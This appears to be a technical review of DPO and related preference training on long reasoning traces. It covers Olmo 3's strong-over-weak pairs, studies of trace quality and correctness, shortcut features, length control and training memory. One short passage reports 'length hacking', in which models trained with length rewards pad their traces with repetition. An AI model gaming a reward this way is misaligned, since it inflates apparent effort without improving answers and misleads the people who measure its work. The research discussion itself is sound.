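Olmo 3 is the best-documented use of delta learning on long traces. Ettinger and colleagues took 200,000 prompts. About 43,000 were about mathematics or code, and most of the rest covered chat, instructions, science and safety. For each prompt, Qwen3 32B wrote the chosen response and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected one, both with thinking switched on.

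The Olmo recipe filters only the chosen responses, removing those on unsuitable topics and those that name another developer's model. It leaves the rejected responses unfiltered because an incorrect one might make the contrast more useful. It does not check whether the chosen answers are correct. Filtering only one side can reveal which response was rejected, since a response in which the model calls itself Qwen is almost certainly the rejected one. This does no harm here, because Olmo should not call itself Qwen anyway.

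Experiments with long traces take a lot of compute, so Ettinger and colleagues first compared prompt mixtures using responses generated without thinking. They then regenerated the three best mixtures with thinking and kept the one that worked best. A prompt's topic did not reliably predict which skills its pairs would improve. For example, in the experiments without thinking, adding more code prompts lowered the scores on code.

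To test whether the contrast mattered, they trained a development version of the 7-billion-parameter model in two ways. One run continued SFT on the chosen traces alone, and the other used DPO on the pairs. The table shows the average over ten benchmarks and five of the individual scores: AIME for competition mathematics, LiveCodeBench for programming, ZebraLogic for logic puzzles, MMLU for knowledge and IFEval for following precise instructions.

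| Model | Average | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench | ZebraLogic | MMLU | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (chosen) | 83.2 | 71.0 | 89.6 | 78.2 | 88.8 | 87.4 |
| Qwen3 0.6B (rejected) | 35.1 | 15.2 | 34.4 | 29.8 | 55.8 | 62.3 |
| Student after SFT | 70.3 | 58.8 | 67.0 | 56.5 | 76.1 | 79.7 |
| Student after SFT on chosen traces | 64.5 | 52.8 | 55.1 | 49.8 | 72.6 | 76.0 |
| Student after DPO | 72.9 | 66.3 | 72.6 | 60.9 | 75.5 | 75.2 |

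Continued SFT lowered all ten scores. DPO raised seven of them, with the largest gains in mathematics and code. DPO also raised the share of AIME problems that the model solved at least once in up to 32 attempts, so it did more than make the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve.

Ettinger and colleagues conjecture that imitating the chosen traces hurt the student because those traces were weaker than the data from the earlier SFT stage. Qwen3 32B, which wrote the traces, scored 13 points higher than the student on average, so the student was not learning from a weaker model. Part of the explanation may be that many of the responses in the earlier stage were checked for correctness, while none of these were. Although the traces were no longer useful for imitation, they were still useful in a comparison.

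The fall in IFEval scores suggests that students don't always learn whatever separates the two generators. Qwen3 32B scores 25 points higher than Qwen3 0.6B on this test, yet DPO lowered the student's score from 79.7 to 75.2, slightly below the result of continued SFT. DPO also lowered the final models' scores, from 77.9 to 75.9 at 7 billion parameters and from 83.7 to 82.3 at 32 billion, though reinforcement learning later raised both above their pre-DPO levels. Perhaps few of the pairs differed in whether they obeyed precise instructions, or perhaps longer reasoning made the model worse at following them.

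The main comparison with thinking on used only one model to generate rejected responses, so it doesn't show how much the size of the gap between chosen and rejected responses mattered. The experiments for Olmo 3's version without thinking give some evidence. Ettinger and colleagues first updated an older pipeline with better generators and a better judge, and found no gain over the old data. They suspected that the generators had become so good that chosen and rejected responses differed little, so they deliberately made the rejected responses worse.

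| Preference data, thinking off | Average over nine benchmarks |
|---|---|
| None | 51.9 |
| Older judged pairs (OLMo 2) | 55.5 |
| Judged pairs from better models | 55.4 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 |
| The same, with the worst response as the rejected one | 57.4 |
| Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B | 57.6 |
| Judged pairs and Qwen3 pairs together | 60.4 |

The best data combined pairs based on model size with pairs based on a judge. The two kinds improved different benchmarks, so a judge can add information that model size doesn't capture.

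### Does the correct answer matter?

In *Decomposing the Delta*, Lee, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied which differences between two reasoning traces a model learns from. They trained Nemotron-8B, an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model, using mathematics problems as prompts. They distinguish the gap in ability between the two models that generate the traces from the gap in quality between the traces in a particular pair.

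The first experiment compared strong and weak preference data. One set paired correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 with incorrect ones. The other paired traces from s1-7B with traces from the smaller s1-3B, without checking any answers. SFT on the chosen traces improved the student with the DeepSeek-R1 set and made it worse with the s1-7B set, but DPO improved it by similar amounts with either set. This result on reasoning traces agrees with delta learning.

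Lee and colleagues then kept s1-3B as the rejected model and used increasingly strong chosen models, up to Nemotron-49B. Mathematics scores hardly changed, while scores on science questions and code rose steadily. The researchers suggest the student was already too good at mathematics to gain much more.

To describe what had changed in the traces, they had gpt-oss-120b rate each one from 1 to 5 on five qualities:

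- factuality, meaning that the trace uses the values and conditions given in the problem
- strategy coherence, meaning that the overall plan makes sense
- step coherence, meaning that each step follows from those before it
- computational precision, meaning freedom from slips in arithmetic and signs
- signal-to-noise, meaning a lack of repetition and digression

The next table gives the average difference between the chosen and rejected ratings, with s1-3B as the rejected model throughout.

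| Chosen model | Factuality | Strategy coherence | Step coherence | Computational precision | Signal-to-noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1-7B | 1.06 | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.53 |
| s1-14B | 1.54 | 1.44 | 1.60 | 1.39 | 0.94 |
| s1-32B | 1.71 | 1.76 | 2.00 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Nemotron-49B | 1.77 | 1.81 | 2.08 | 1.69 | 1.34 |

All five differences grow together, so these runs cannot show which of them matters, or whether the student learned from something else that changes with the generator.

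Lee and colleagues tested how the correctness of the traces in a pair affects training. They sampled traces from one model, Nemotron-4B, on 3,500 problems and built pairs in all four combinations, named here with the preferred trace first: correct over wrong, correct over correct, wrong over wrong, and wrong over correct. Every combination raised the mathematics score, from about 71.1 to between 71.9 and 73.0, even when the student was trained to prefer wrong answers to correct ones. Correct over wrong did best and wrong over wrong did worst.

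They conclude that correctness is only part of the signal and that much of the rest comes from the quality of the reasoning. The result does not easily support this. Correct traces presumably contain better reasoning on average, so pairs that prefer wrong traces to correct ones should teach worse reasoning as well as worse answers. If even these pairs help, some of the gain more likely has nothing to do with which trace was chosen. DPO on any traces from Nemotron-4B might, for example, change the length or format of the student's output. A run with randomly assigned labels would test this. In Geng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, reversed pairs did harm and equal pairs did almost nothing, as delta learning predicts.

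The differences may also be mostly noise. If the mathematics score is a plain average over the seven benchmarks, its sampling error is probably about half a point, so the difference between two scores has an error of about 0.7. The best and worst combinations are only 1.1 points apart, and comparing the highest and lowest of four results tends to exaggerate the gap. All four gains also depend on the same baseline, so if the baseline score was half a point too low by chance, every gain would look half a point too large. On science questions, the four combinations span just 0.63 points. The safest reading is that this experiment found no large effect of correctness. It is too imprecise to rank the four kinds of pairs, which would require repeated training runs.

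### Selecting pairs by the judged gap

Lee and colleagues also tested whether training on the pairs with the largest gaps is more effective. They started with 16,500 pairs in which a trace from s1-32B was preferred to one from s1-3B. For each of the five qualities, they selected the 1,000, 2,500 or 5,000 pairs with the largest difference. Even 1,000 pairs raised scores by up to 2 points on easier mathematics and 2.3 on harder problems. With 5,000 pairs, accuracy on the harder problems was within 0.65 points either side of the 60% that the full set gave. Selecting by step coherence worked most consistently.

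This is decent evidence that 5,000 pairs were enough for this student. It is weaker evidence that the selection mattered, because the main comparison is with the full set rather than with 5,000 random pairs. If DPO needs only a few thousand pairs to produce most of the improvement, a random subset might do about as well. Fewer pairs also mean fewer updates, which may have helped, since Olmo 3's results on some tasks got worse when training went on too long. Step coherence leads the other qualities by only around a point or less, based on single scores, and a judge that rates one aspect of a trace highly may well rate the others highly too.

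### When one pair of generators is not enough

Delta learning has also failed where it might have been expected to work. In *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026) started with the preference data for OLMo 2 1B, in which a judge had ranked responses from many models. They kept the prompts but replaced each pair of responses with one from a larger model and one from a smaller model, then trained with length-normalised DPO.

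In the first test, Qwen3 4B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B wrote the rejected ones. The original data improved all six students. The new data improved three and made the other three worse, one by 3.0 points. Curci and colleagues then trained four of the students on data from five different pairs of generators, including one with Qwen3 32B for the chosen responses and Qwen3 0.6B for the rejected ones. They also tried a dataset from nine generators, using benchmark scores to decide which models should write the chosen responses. The table gives the change in each student's average over seven benchmarks.

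| Student | Original judged pairs | One pair of generators (mean of five) | Nine generators, no judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | +3.18 | +0.55 | +1.45 |
| Gemma 2 2B | +3.83 | +0.82 | +2.00 |
| Qwen1.5 4B | +2.64 | +0.15 | +0.54 |
| Mistral 7B | +0.52 | +0.14 | +0.06 |

A mismatch between the students and the prompts does not seem to explain this. OLMo 2 1B, the model the data was made for, gained 4.80 points from the original pairs but lost 0.14 on average when the pairs came from only two generators.

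Curci and colleagues generated these responses with thinking disabled, so none contained a thinking trace. They also set a limit of 2,048 tokens and discarded any response that reached it. Their results therefore don't directly contradict those of Olmo 3's thinking model. But the lack of thinking can't fully explain the small gains, because Ettinger and colleagues gained 5.7 points with thinking off and with two of the same generators, Qwen3 32B and 0.6B. Geng and colleagues likewise raised OLMo 2 7B from 50.0 to 55.0 with pairs from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B, slightly more than the judged data gave.

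Differences in the students and the training may account for the conflict. Six of the seven students in the new study were finished chat models, and four of the seven had 4 billion parameters or fewer. Each run lasted 1,000 steps with 128 pairs per step, whereas Ettinger and colleagues chose the amount of data by experiment. Curci and colleagues did search over learning rates, and found that single-generator pairs needed much lower ones because higher rates sometimes left the student worse than before training. Shorter training might also have helped. Until somebody varies these factors one at a time, it is hard to predict whether a new student will gain five points from such pairs or not improve at all.

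### Shortcuts that a pair can teach

Curci and colleagues blame differences that reveal which model wrote a response but have nothing to do with its quality. Suppose the strong generator puts its final answer in a box 90% of the time and the weak one 40% of the time. A student that looks only for the box, and guesses when both responses have one or neither does, picks the chosen response 75% of the time. In general, if the two models show some feature with probabilities $p_c$ and $p_r$, the accuracy of this rule is

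$$\frac12+\frac12\,|p_c-p_r|$$

Adding more prompts does not weaken the shortcut, because the same two models write every pair. Averages can also hide it. A strong model might use more bullet points than the weak one in chat and fewer in mathematics, so that their overall averages match. The student can still learn a different shortcut for each kind of prompt.

Length is the easiest of these features to measure. The chosen response was longer in about 82% of the pairs from Qwen3 32B and 0.6B, compared with 55% in the original data. In Olmo 3's own pairs without thinking, about a fifth of the chosen responses were at least 564 tokens longer than the rejected ones, and Ettinger and colleagues filtered the chat pairs to limit this difference. Length-normalised DPO corrects the margin for length, but the student can still learn to write longer responses.

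The chosen and rejected responses in the OLMo 2 pairs were almost the same length, yet the pairs still gave poor results, so Curci and colleagues looked at style. They described answers to grade-school mathematics problems by 11 formatting features, such as bold text, numbered lists and boxed answers, and trained a simple classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones. The classifier scored a random chosen response higher than a random rejected one 83% of the time for one of the OLMo 2 pairs of generators, and 100% of the time for another pair that they included as an extreme case.

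During DPO, students also learned to rank the single-generator pairs correctly much more often than the original pairs, without a matching gain on benchmarks. This is consistent with their having found a shortcut, but it would also happen if the quality gap were larger and easier to see.

The test with nine generators is also indirect, because it changed which models were used as well as how many. A cleaner comparison pools only the generators from the single-pair runs. With this pool, the four students gained 0.79, 1.21, 0.11 and 0.49 points, compared with average gains of 0.55, 0.82, 0.15 and 0.14 for the separate pairs. Three of the four did slightly better, so variety seems to help a little, but most of the advantage of the judged data remains unexplained.

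Thinking traces can also let a student learn shortcuts. A model with 0.6 billion parameters may repeat itself, reach its length limit before it answers, or switch into another language, and a student can learn to avoid all of these without learning to reason any better. Avoiding them is still an improvement for a weak student, but a student that never makes these mistakes will find the pair easy to rank and learn little from it. A simple precaution is to check before training how well length and formatting alone predict the labels. High accuracy is only a warning, since good reasoning may also differ in length and formatting.

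### Pairs from the model's own samples

The same model writes both traces in an on-policy pair, so no difference between them comes from using different models. A feature such as length can then predict the label only if it correlates with success or failure on the problem. If wrong attempts tend to be longer, for example, the student can still learn to write shorter traces.

A second advantage is that the rejected traces contain mistakes the student itself makes. Many of Qwen3 0.6B's mistakes are probably ones a 7-billion-parameter student would hardly ever make, so lowering their probability corrects little and can trigger the squeezing effect.

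Kim and colleagues make a more formal case for fresh samples. They compare a response's actual win rate with the win rate implied by the current model. If a trace wins 80% of its comparisons and the implied rate is 60%, a gradient step raises the trace's probability; if the implied rate is 90%, the step lowers it. The size of the change is proportional to the difference between the two rates and to how often the response occurs in the data. Their theorem treats responses as independent of one another, which they acknowledge is unrealistic for text.

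In a dataset with one strong and one weak response per prompt, each response is compared only once, so the chosen one has an observed win rate of 100% and the rejected one 0%, whatever the real difference in quality. As a result, the loss keeps pushing the two apart. A fixed dataset also becomes off-policy as the model changes. Kim and colleagues recommend online DPO, in which each round trains on a set of pairs, makes the trained model the new reference and uses it to generate the next set. Pang and colleagues found higher accuracy after four rounds of fresh samples than after one, which fits this advice, although the later rounds also added training.

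None of these experiments compares on-policy pairs with strong-over-weak pairs on long traces, using the same student and the same amount of computing. The two approaches also suit different problems. A student's own samples are most informative on problems it solves only some of the time. If it never solves a problem, a stronger model has to write the correct trace for the pair.

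## Can preference pairs make a model think longer or shorter?

Researchers can build preference pairs to make a model think longer or shorter, though a model can also pick up a length preference from its training pairs by accident. DPO lengthens the model's thinking if the chosen trace is the longer one in each pair, and shortens it if the chosen trace is the shorter one. Pairs that favour short traces can halve the length of a model's output with little loss of accuracy on easier mathematics. The effect on the hardest problems is less certain, and some loss functions do make reasoning worse.

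### Pairs that favour long thinking

In *Thinking Preference Optimization*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 17,000 problems with traces from DeepSeek-R1. Accuracy and output length rose quickly, then levelled off after about 1,200 steps. New traces are expensive, so to improve the model further they reused the old ones as chosen responses. For the rejected responses, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct wrote short solutions to the same problems.

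ThinkPO is ordinary DPO on preference pairs, with β = 0.01. In 8,080 of the pairs, both responses reached the same answer, so the two did not differ in correctness. Another 2,000 pairs had different answers.

| Benchmark | Accuracy after SFT | Accuracy after ThinkPO | Tokens after SFT | Tokens after ThinkPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 93.9 | 93.0 | 1,310 | 1,599 |
| MATH-500 | 82.8 | 83.4 | 5,603 | 7,568 |
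| GPQA (science) | 35.4 | 36.9 | 5,845 | 7,933 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.5 | 46.9 | 11,251 | 14,200 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 26.7 | 21,579 | 23,901 |

Yang and colleagues summarise this as an 8.6% improvement in accuracy and a 25.9% increase in length. The 8.6% is an average of relative changes, and most of it comes from AIME, where the model solved eight of 30 problems instead of six. Average accuracy rose by 2.1 percentage points.

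Results were mixed on models distilled by other groups. Bespoke-Stratos-7B gained 2.5 points on average. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B improved from 87.4% to 91.2% on MATH-500 but fell from 56.7% to 43.3% on AIME, where it solved four fewer problems. Its average over the five benchmarks fell by 1.3 points, and its outputs got longer on all five.

It is unclear how much of the benefit comes from length. DeepSeek-R1 reasons far better than Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, so these are also strong-over-weak pairs, and delta learning could explain the gains. Pairing long and short correct traces from DeepSeek-R1 alone would separate the two explanations.

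In one of the paper's own experiments, Yang and colleagues trained Bespoke-Stratos-7B on three sets of 1,000 pairs, in which the chosen response was longer by an average of 621, 1,525 or 4,758 tokens. The set with the smallest difference gave the best average accuracy, 58.2%, compared with 55.2% and 55.7% for the other two sets. Nearly all of that lead came from AIME again, so the safest conclusion is that larger differences in length did not help.

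Longer output does not always contain more reasoning. *A Survey of Efficient Reasoning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes "length hacking", in which models trained with length-based rewards extend their traces on difficult questions by repeating themselves.

### Pairs that favour short thinking

Moonshot, a Chinese AI company, instead used DPO to shorten the reasoning of its Kimi k1.5 model, as one of several "long-to-short" methods. The model samples several solutions to a problem, and the shortest correct one becomes the chosen response. The rejected response is either a longer wrong solution or a correct one at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen response.

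*Kimi k1.5 Technical Report* (2025) compares long-thinking and short-thinking versions of the model. The short version scored 94.6% on MATH-500, compared with 96.2% for the long one. On AIME, a harder test, it scored 60.8% compared with 77.5%, a gap about ten times as large. These scores don't measure the effect of DPO alone, because Moonshot also merged the weights of long- and short-thinking models and, as morluto explains in a blog post, ran a separate phase of reinforcement learning with stronger length penalties.

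Hong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pruning Long Chain-of-Thought of Large Reasoning Models via Small-Scale Preference Optimization*, isolate the effect of the pairs. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 1,389 mathematics problems and kept only the problems that the model solved every time, which left 988 for the 7-billion-parameter model. For each problem, they used the shortest solution as the chosen response and the longest as the rejected one. They trained for 50 steps on about 400 pairs.

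Their loss, LCPO, is ORPO without its imitation term. With $p$ again standing for a response's typical per-token probability,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LCPO}}=-\log\sigma\left(\log\frac{p(y_w)}{1-p(y_w)}-\log\frac{p(y_l)}{1-p(y_l)}\right)$$

The slope of the log-odds with respect to $\log p$ is $1/(1-p)$. At an average log-probability of −0.3 per token, $p$ is 0.74 and the slope is 3.9, so LCPO behaves much like SimPO with a β of about 4 and no target margin.

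The table shows accuracy and average output length before and after training, for two models that DeepSeek had distilled from R1.

| Benchmark | 7B accuracy | 7B tokens | 1.5B accuracy | 1.5B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.8 → 93.0 | 1,677 → 796 | 86.3 → 85.8 | 2,457 → 946 |
| MATH-500 | 92.2 → 91.4 | 4,223 → 2,033 | 83.0 → 83.2 | 5,665 → 2,397 |
| AMC 2023 | 88.0 → 86.9 | 6,966 → 3,108 | 70.6 → 70.5 | 10,162 → 4,026 |
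| OlympiadBench | 56.8 → 56.1 | 8,789 → 4,222 | 44.7 → 44.8 | 11,715 → 4,921 |
| AIME 2024 | 51.5 → 48.8 | 13,411 → 6,892 | 29.2 → 29.6 | 16,355 → 8,810 |

Outputs shrank by half with almost no loss in scores. The largest loss, 2.7 points, was on the hardest test, but chance could easily explain it because each AIME score averages 16 attempts at only 30 problems. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model lost 0.6 points while its outputs shrank by 44%.

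Ordinary DPO, trained on the same pairs, also shortened the larger model's MATH-500 output by 33%, while accuracy went from 92.2% to 92.0%. SimPO shortened it by only 11%, but Hong and colleagues trained SimPO at a tenth of the learning rate they used for DPO and LCPO, so the comparison is weak evidence about SimPO's loss.

Training examples were limited to 2,300 tokens, and the chosen traces averaged 2,232. If the code cut off anything longer, as is usual, many rejected traces lost their endings, and the model would have been trained on complete chosen traces and incomplete rejected ones. That may be a good way to encourage brevity, but the loss would rarely have covered the later parts of a long trace, where a model often rechecks its answer.

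### Why accuracy fell when the chosen trace was short

Pan, Yu and colleagues (2026) got worse results from plain DPO in *ChainPrune*. They rebuilt Kimi's pairs using the same two distilled models and nearly 10,000 problems, and compared several ways of shortening the traces. Each cell below gives the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy, then the average number of tokens in its correct answers.

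| Training | MATH-500 | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92.4 (3,709) | 90.5 (5,407) | 54.8 (7,346) | 42.3 (6,892) | 31.3 (3,961) |
| SFT on Kimi-style chosen traces | 90.8 (1,891) | 92.2 (3,824) | 54.4 (6,296) | 39.8 (5,570) | 33.4 (3,494) |
| DPO on Kimi-style pairs | 90.4 (2,777) | 86.9 (4,265) | 51.3 (6,144) | 38.3 (5,292) | 17.0 (1,953) |
| SimPO on DAST pairs | 91.8 (3,264) | 88.9 (4,774) | 53.8 (6,909) | 40.6 (6,595) | 32.2 (3,370) |
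| ChainPrune | 93.0 (2,170) | 91.3 (3,771) | 58.3 (5,688) | 42.5 (5,351) | 35.0 (3,048) |

DAST, another method for building pairs, sets each problem's token budget by how often the model solves it. Measuring length only on correct answers understates how much a model writes, since wrong answers tend to be longer. It also makes a model that solves more hard problems look more verbose.

DPO on the Kimi-style pairs lowered accuracy on all five benchmarks and nearly halved it on code, although all the training problems were mathematical. The 1.5-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell by only 0.8 points on AIME 2024, rose by nearly two points on AIME 2025 and AMC, and stayed the same on code.

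Pan and colleagues attribute the decline to gradient entanglement, in which lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the chosen one. They followed 1,000 pairs during DPO training. Both responses became less probable in 75.4% of the pairs and more probable in 21.2%. The chosen response became more probable and the rejected one less probable, as intended, in only 3.4%. SimPO also moved both responses in the same direction in 85.6% of pairs.

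Length makes this problem worse when the chosen trace is short. If one trace in a pair has 4,000 tokens and the other has 600, a summed loss applies 87% of its token-level pushes to the longer one. ThinkPO prefers the longer trace, so it mostly makes good traces more probable. Long-to-short DPO uses the same formula but prefers the shorter trace, so it mostly makes text less probable, and much of that text is sound but long-winded reasoning.

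ChainPrune adds an imitation term for the chosen trace to the DPO loss, as Pang and colleagues do. Unlike them, it does not divide this term by length, so the term's protection does not weaken on long traces.

Adding the term to the Kimi-style pairs raised accuracy from 51.3% to 55.8% on AIME 2024 and from 90.4% to 92.8% on MATH-500. Correct MATH-500 answers also shrank from 2,777 tokens to 2,373. Since the pairs stayed the same, this is good evidence that the loss caused the decline. SFT on the chosen traces alone scored below the combined loss on both benchmarks, so the comparison with longer traces also contributes.

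### Pruning a trace before training on it

ChainPrune also changes the chosen traces. The shortest of 16 samples may still contain detours, and drawing hundreds of samples makes the shortest one only slightly shorter. Pan and colleagues instead combine parts of different samples:

1. They split each trace into steps at blank lines and compute an embedding for every step.
2. If two steps from different traces have similar embeddings, and swapping one for the other does not make the model less certain about the text, they merge the steps. The traces become a tree with shared nodes.
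3. The chosen response is a path through the tree that reaches the correct answer with few tokens and few steps.
4. Rejected responses are correct paths with at least five more steps and 1.5 times as many tokens, or wrong paths that are longer on both counts.

Steps are counted as well as tokens because a trace can use fewer tokens but more steps if its argument is split into many terse fragments. For only 34% of problems, the correct trace with the fewest tokens also had the fewest steps.

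The spliced traces save some tokens, but the imitation term accounts for most of the recovery in accuracy. When both methods included that term, ChainPrune's pairs gave 58.3% on AIME 2024 and the Kimi-style pairs gave 55.8%, a difference that could be due to chance. On MATH-500, they scored 93.0% and 92.8%, with 2,170 and 2,373 tokens respectively. Splicing also assumes that a step depends mainly on the text just before it, so it could remove a definition that a proof needs 3,000 tokens later.

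The finding about the imitation term seems to contradict Hong and colleagues, who argue that such a term makes a model learn a length preference more slowly. They compared LCPO with ORPO, which has the term, and ORPO's results approached LCPO's as they gave the preference part more weight. The amount of training may explain the disagreement. Hong and colleagues trained for 50 steps on problems that the model always solves. Chosen traces have little time to lose probability in so few steps, and an imitation term mostly weakens the preference signal. Pan and colleagues used about seven times as many problems and presumably trained for longer. Nobody has run both recipes for the same number of steps.

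### Rewarding brevity with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning can pursue the same aim by giving short correct answers a higher reward. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, use

$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{correct}]\left(1-\alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L-\bar L}{s}\right)\right)$$

where $L$ is the length of the response, and $\bar L$ and $s$ are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the correct responses to that prompt. At α = 0.2, a correct response one standard deviation shorter than average earns 0.95, one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.85, and a wrong one earns 0. Brevity matters, but correctness matters far more.

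A pair of correct traces does not weigh length against accuracy. It favours the shorter trace whether it saves 100 tokens or 10,000. If shortening begins to cause mistakes, a fixed dataset won't show them, whereas in reinforcement learning they appear in new samples and lower the reward.

With α = 0.1, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model's MATH-500 traces fell from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800, and accuracy fell by one point. With α = 0.2, its AIME traces fell from about 14,000 tokens to 9,000, and accuracy fell by two points. Compared with reinforcement learning without a length penalty, the model trained with α = 0.2 used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K but only 22% fewer on AIME, so its traces shrank most on the easier problems.

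Arora and Zanette also tried DPO, pairing the longest and shortest correct solutions. It shortened outputs meaningfully only at the highest of three learning rates, 10⁻⁵, and the result looked worse than stopping generation at a token limit. This is weaker evidence against DPO than it appears, because Hong and colleagues got a 33% reduction in length with DPO at half that learning rate, on the same model and with similar pairs. Apart from the choice of problems, it is hard to say which difference in the set-up mattered.

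Hong and colleagues compared their LCPO model with one that Arora and Zanette had trained with reinforcement learning and released. The reinforcement learning model cut more tokens on GSM8K (79%, compared with 53% for LCPO), while the LCPO model cut more on AIME (49%, compared with 24%). On AIME, the reinforcement learning model scored 48.1% and the LCPO model 48.8%. LCPO also took far less compute, at an estimated 10 GPU-hours including sampling, compared with 560 for reinforcement learning.

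Reinforcement learning can also shorten traces too much. In *Stable Reinforcement Learning for Efficient Reasoning* (2025), a plain length penalty cut Qwen3-8B's output by 89.9% and its accuracy by 13.4%. Accuracy began to fall after only 40 steps.

Arora and Zanette identified one cause of such collapses. Suppose every response in a group is correct and the rewards are spread evenly between $1-\alpha$ and 1. GRPO's usual division by the standard deviation then gives the shortest response an advantage of

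$$\frac{\alpha/2}{\alpha/\sqrt{12}}=\sqrt3$$

for any α. A penalty meant to be gentle has the same effect as a severe one, so they leave the division out. Liu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *DLER*, likewise blame poor optimisation for the lost accuracy. With a better training recipe and a simple cut-off as the only length penalty, they removed over 70% of tokens and still exceeded the accuracy of earlier methods.

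### Has the trace lost repetition or checks?

Shortening a trace can remove either useless text or a check that would have caught an error. One of ThinkPO's example outputs contains both. The problem is to count the two-digit numbers that divide both 100 and 150, and the correct answer is three (10, 25 and 50). Before ThinkPO, the model listed 10 but wrongly excluded it as a single-digit number, and answered two. After ThinkPO, it again arrived at two first, but then tested the numbers one by one and corrected the answer to three. It then confirmed this several more times, which made the trace longer without improving the answer.

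The value of a check depends on how likely the answer is to be wrong. Let $e$ be the chance that the first answer is wrong, $c$ the chance that a check repairs a wrong answer, and $d$ the chance that it spoils a right one. The check changes accuracy by

$$e\,c-(1-e)\,d$$

With $c=0.5$ and $d=0.01$, the gain is almost zero on an easy problem with $e=0.02$ and 24.5 points on a hard one with $e=0.5$.

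Preferring the shortest correct sample can teach a model to skip useful checks. Suppose a model checks its work in eight of 16 attempts at a problem, and is right 80% of the time with the check and 60% without. At least one unchecked attempt will almost certainly be right, and the shortest correct attempt will probably be an unchecked one. The pair then favours skipping a check that raised accuracy by 20 percentage points. Using only problems that the model always solves avoids this, because the check was unnecessary on those problems.

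But the habit can spread to other problems. Hong and colleagues chose easy training problems partly to preserve exploration on difficult ones, yet their models' AIME traces shrank almost as much as the others. Their results suggest that the distilled models' traces contained so much repetition that this shortening did little harm. The original 7-billion-parameter model had written more on the easiest MATH-500 problems than on slightly harder ones, a clear sign of waste. After training, it wrote less on the easiest problems and its accuracy rose.

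Pan and colleagues tried to measure which kinds of steps had been removed by having three models vote on whether individual steps in MATH-500 traces were faulty, redundant or useless as reflection. After ChainPrune, the traces had 51% fewer steps overall, 66% fewer redundant steps and 62% fewer useless reflections, so the pruning was somewhat selective. SFT removed 47% of steps but only 26% of the redundant ones. However, the judges did not count how many useful checks were lost, and MATH-500 is so easy for this model that losing them would not show in its results.

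Average accuracy can also hide such a loss, because checking doesn't help on problems the model always or never solves. A more sensitive test would use problems the original model solves only some of the time and compare its success rate on each before and after training. If the rate stays the same, the missing text was probably repetition.

Preference pairs can also train a model to adjust the length of its responses to a problem's difficulty. When Hong and colleagues evaluated a released DAST model, it used 35% fewer tokens than the original on GSM8K but 15% more on AIME, where its accuracy fell by only 0.6 points. Across six mathematics benchmarks, though, the original model was slightly more accurate and its outputs were shorter on average.

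## What does training on pairs of long traces require in practice?

The main obstacle to DPO on long traces is memory, most of which can be taken up by intermediate results rather than the models. Traces also have to fit under a length limit, and small numerical errors add up over thousands of tokens. The loss can fall normally while the model gets worse, so it doesn't always reveal these problems.

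### Where the memory goes

Each DPO update scores two responses under two models. For a model with 7 billion parameters, the frozen reference model takes 14 GB of memory at 16 bits per parameter. The model in training takes about 112 GB, because the usual optimiser, Adam, keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights and two running averages alongside the 16-bit weights and gradients. These amounts don't depend on the length of the responses, and the training code can divide them among GPUs. Ettinger and colleagues used 32 GPUs for the preference stage of their 7-billion-parameter thinking model, so an even split would put about 4 GB on each.

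The memory needed for logits grows with response length, because the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary at each position. With 16,384 positions, a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens and 4 bytes per score, the logits for one response take 9.8 GB. A pair takes 19.7 GB, and the gradients of these logits take the same amount again, so a single pair can fill about half of an 80 GB GPU.

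The loss uses only one number per position, the log-probability of the response's token there. Chunked loss computation can therefore calculate the logits for, say, 1,024 positions at a time, which takes 0.6 GB of memory, add the log-probabilities to a running total and discard the logits. The pair's gradient weight, $\sigma(-m)$, depends on the totals for both responses, but it multiplies the whole gradient, so the code can compute unweighted gradients chunk by chunk and scale them at the end.

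Fused operations save memory by carrying out several steps in one pass on the GPU without storing the intermediate results. Open Instruct, the code Ai2 used for Olmo 3's preference stage, supports LigerKernel, a library of these operations.

Activations, the intermediate results inside each layer, also take more memory as traces get longer. A common remedy is to store only each layer's input and recompute the rest when calculating gradients. Olmo 3 7B has 32 layers and represents each token by 4,096 numbers, so the layer inputs for 16,384 tokens take 4.3 GB at 16 bits each. Recomputation adds roughly one forward pass, which makes a training step about a third longer.

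### Scoring with the reference model once

The reference model never changes, so its log-likelihood for each response stays the same. According to Ai2's documentation, Open Instruct computes these log-likelihoods for the whole dataset before training, stores them and then removes the reference model from memory. Users see no training loss until this is finished.

The cached reference log-probabilities fit easily on a disk. *Reference logprobs cache (DPO)*, by the user camilablank, describes a cache for 259,922 pairs that holds one 32-bit number per response, or about 2 MB in total. Methods that need the log-ratio of individual tokens, such as SamPO and TGDPO, require a larger cache, which would take about 10 GB for 150,000 pairs with 8,000 tokens per response.

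Caching the reference model's scores saves memory, but it doesn't save computation if training makes only one pass over the data, because the reference model still has to score every response once. It does save computation when several runs share a cache, for example in a search over learning rates.

A cache is valid only for the exact text and settings that produced it. Open Instruct names its cache file after a hash of the settings, including the dataset, base model, length limit and loss type. If someone lowers the length limit from 16,000 tokens to 8,000 and reuses the old scores, the log-ratio of a long response compares 8,000 tokens under the trained model with 16,000 under the reference model. Fireworks AI tells its customers to keep the base model, tokenizer and conversation formatting consistent with the cache.

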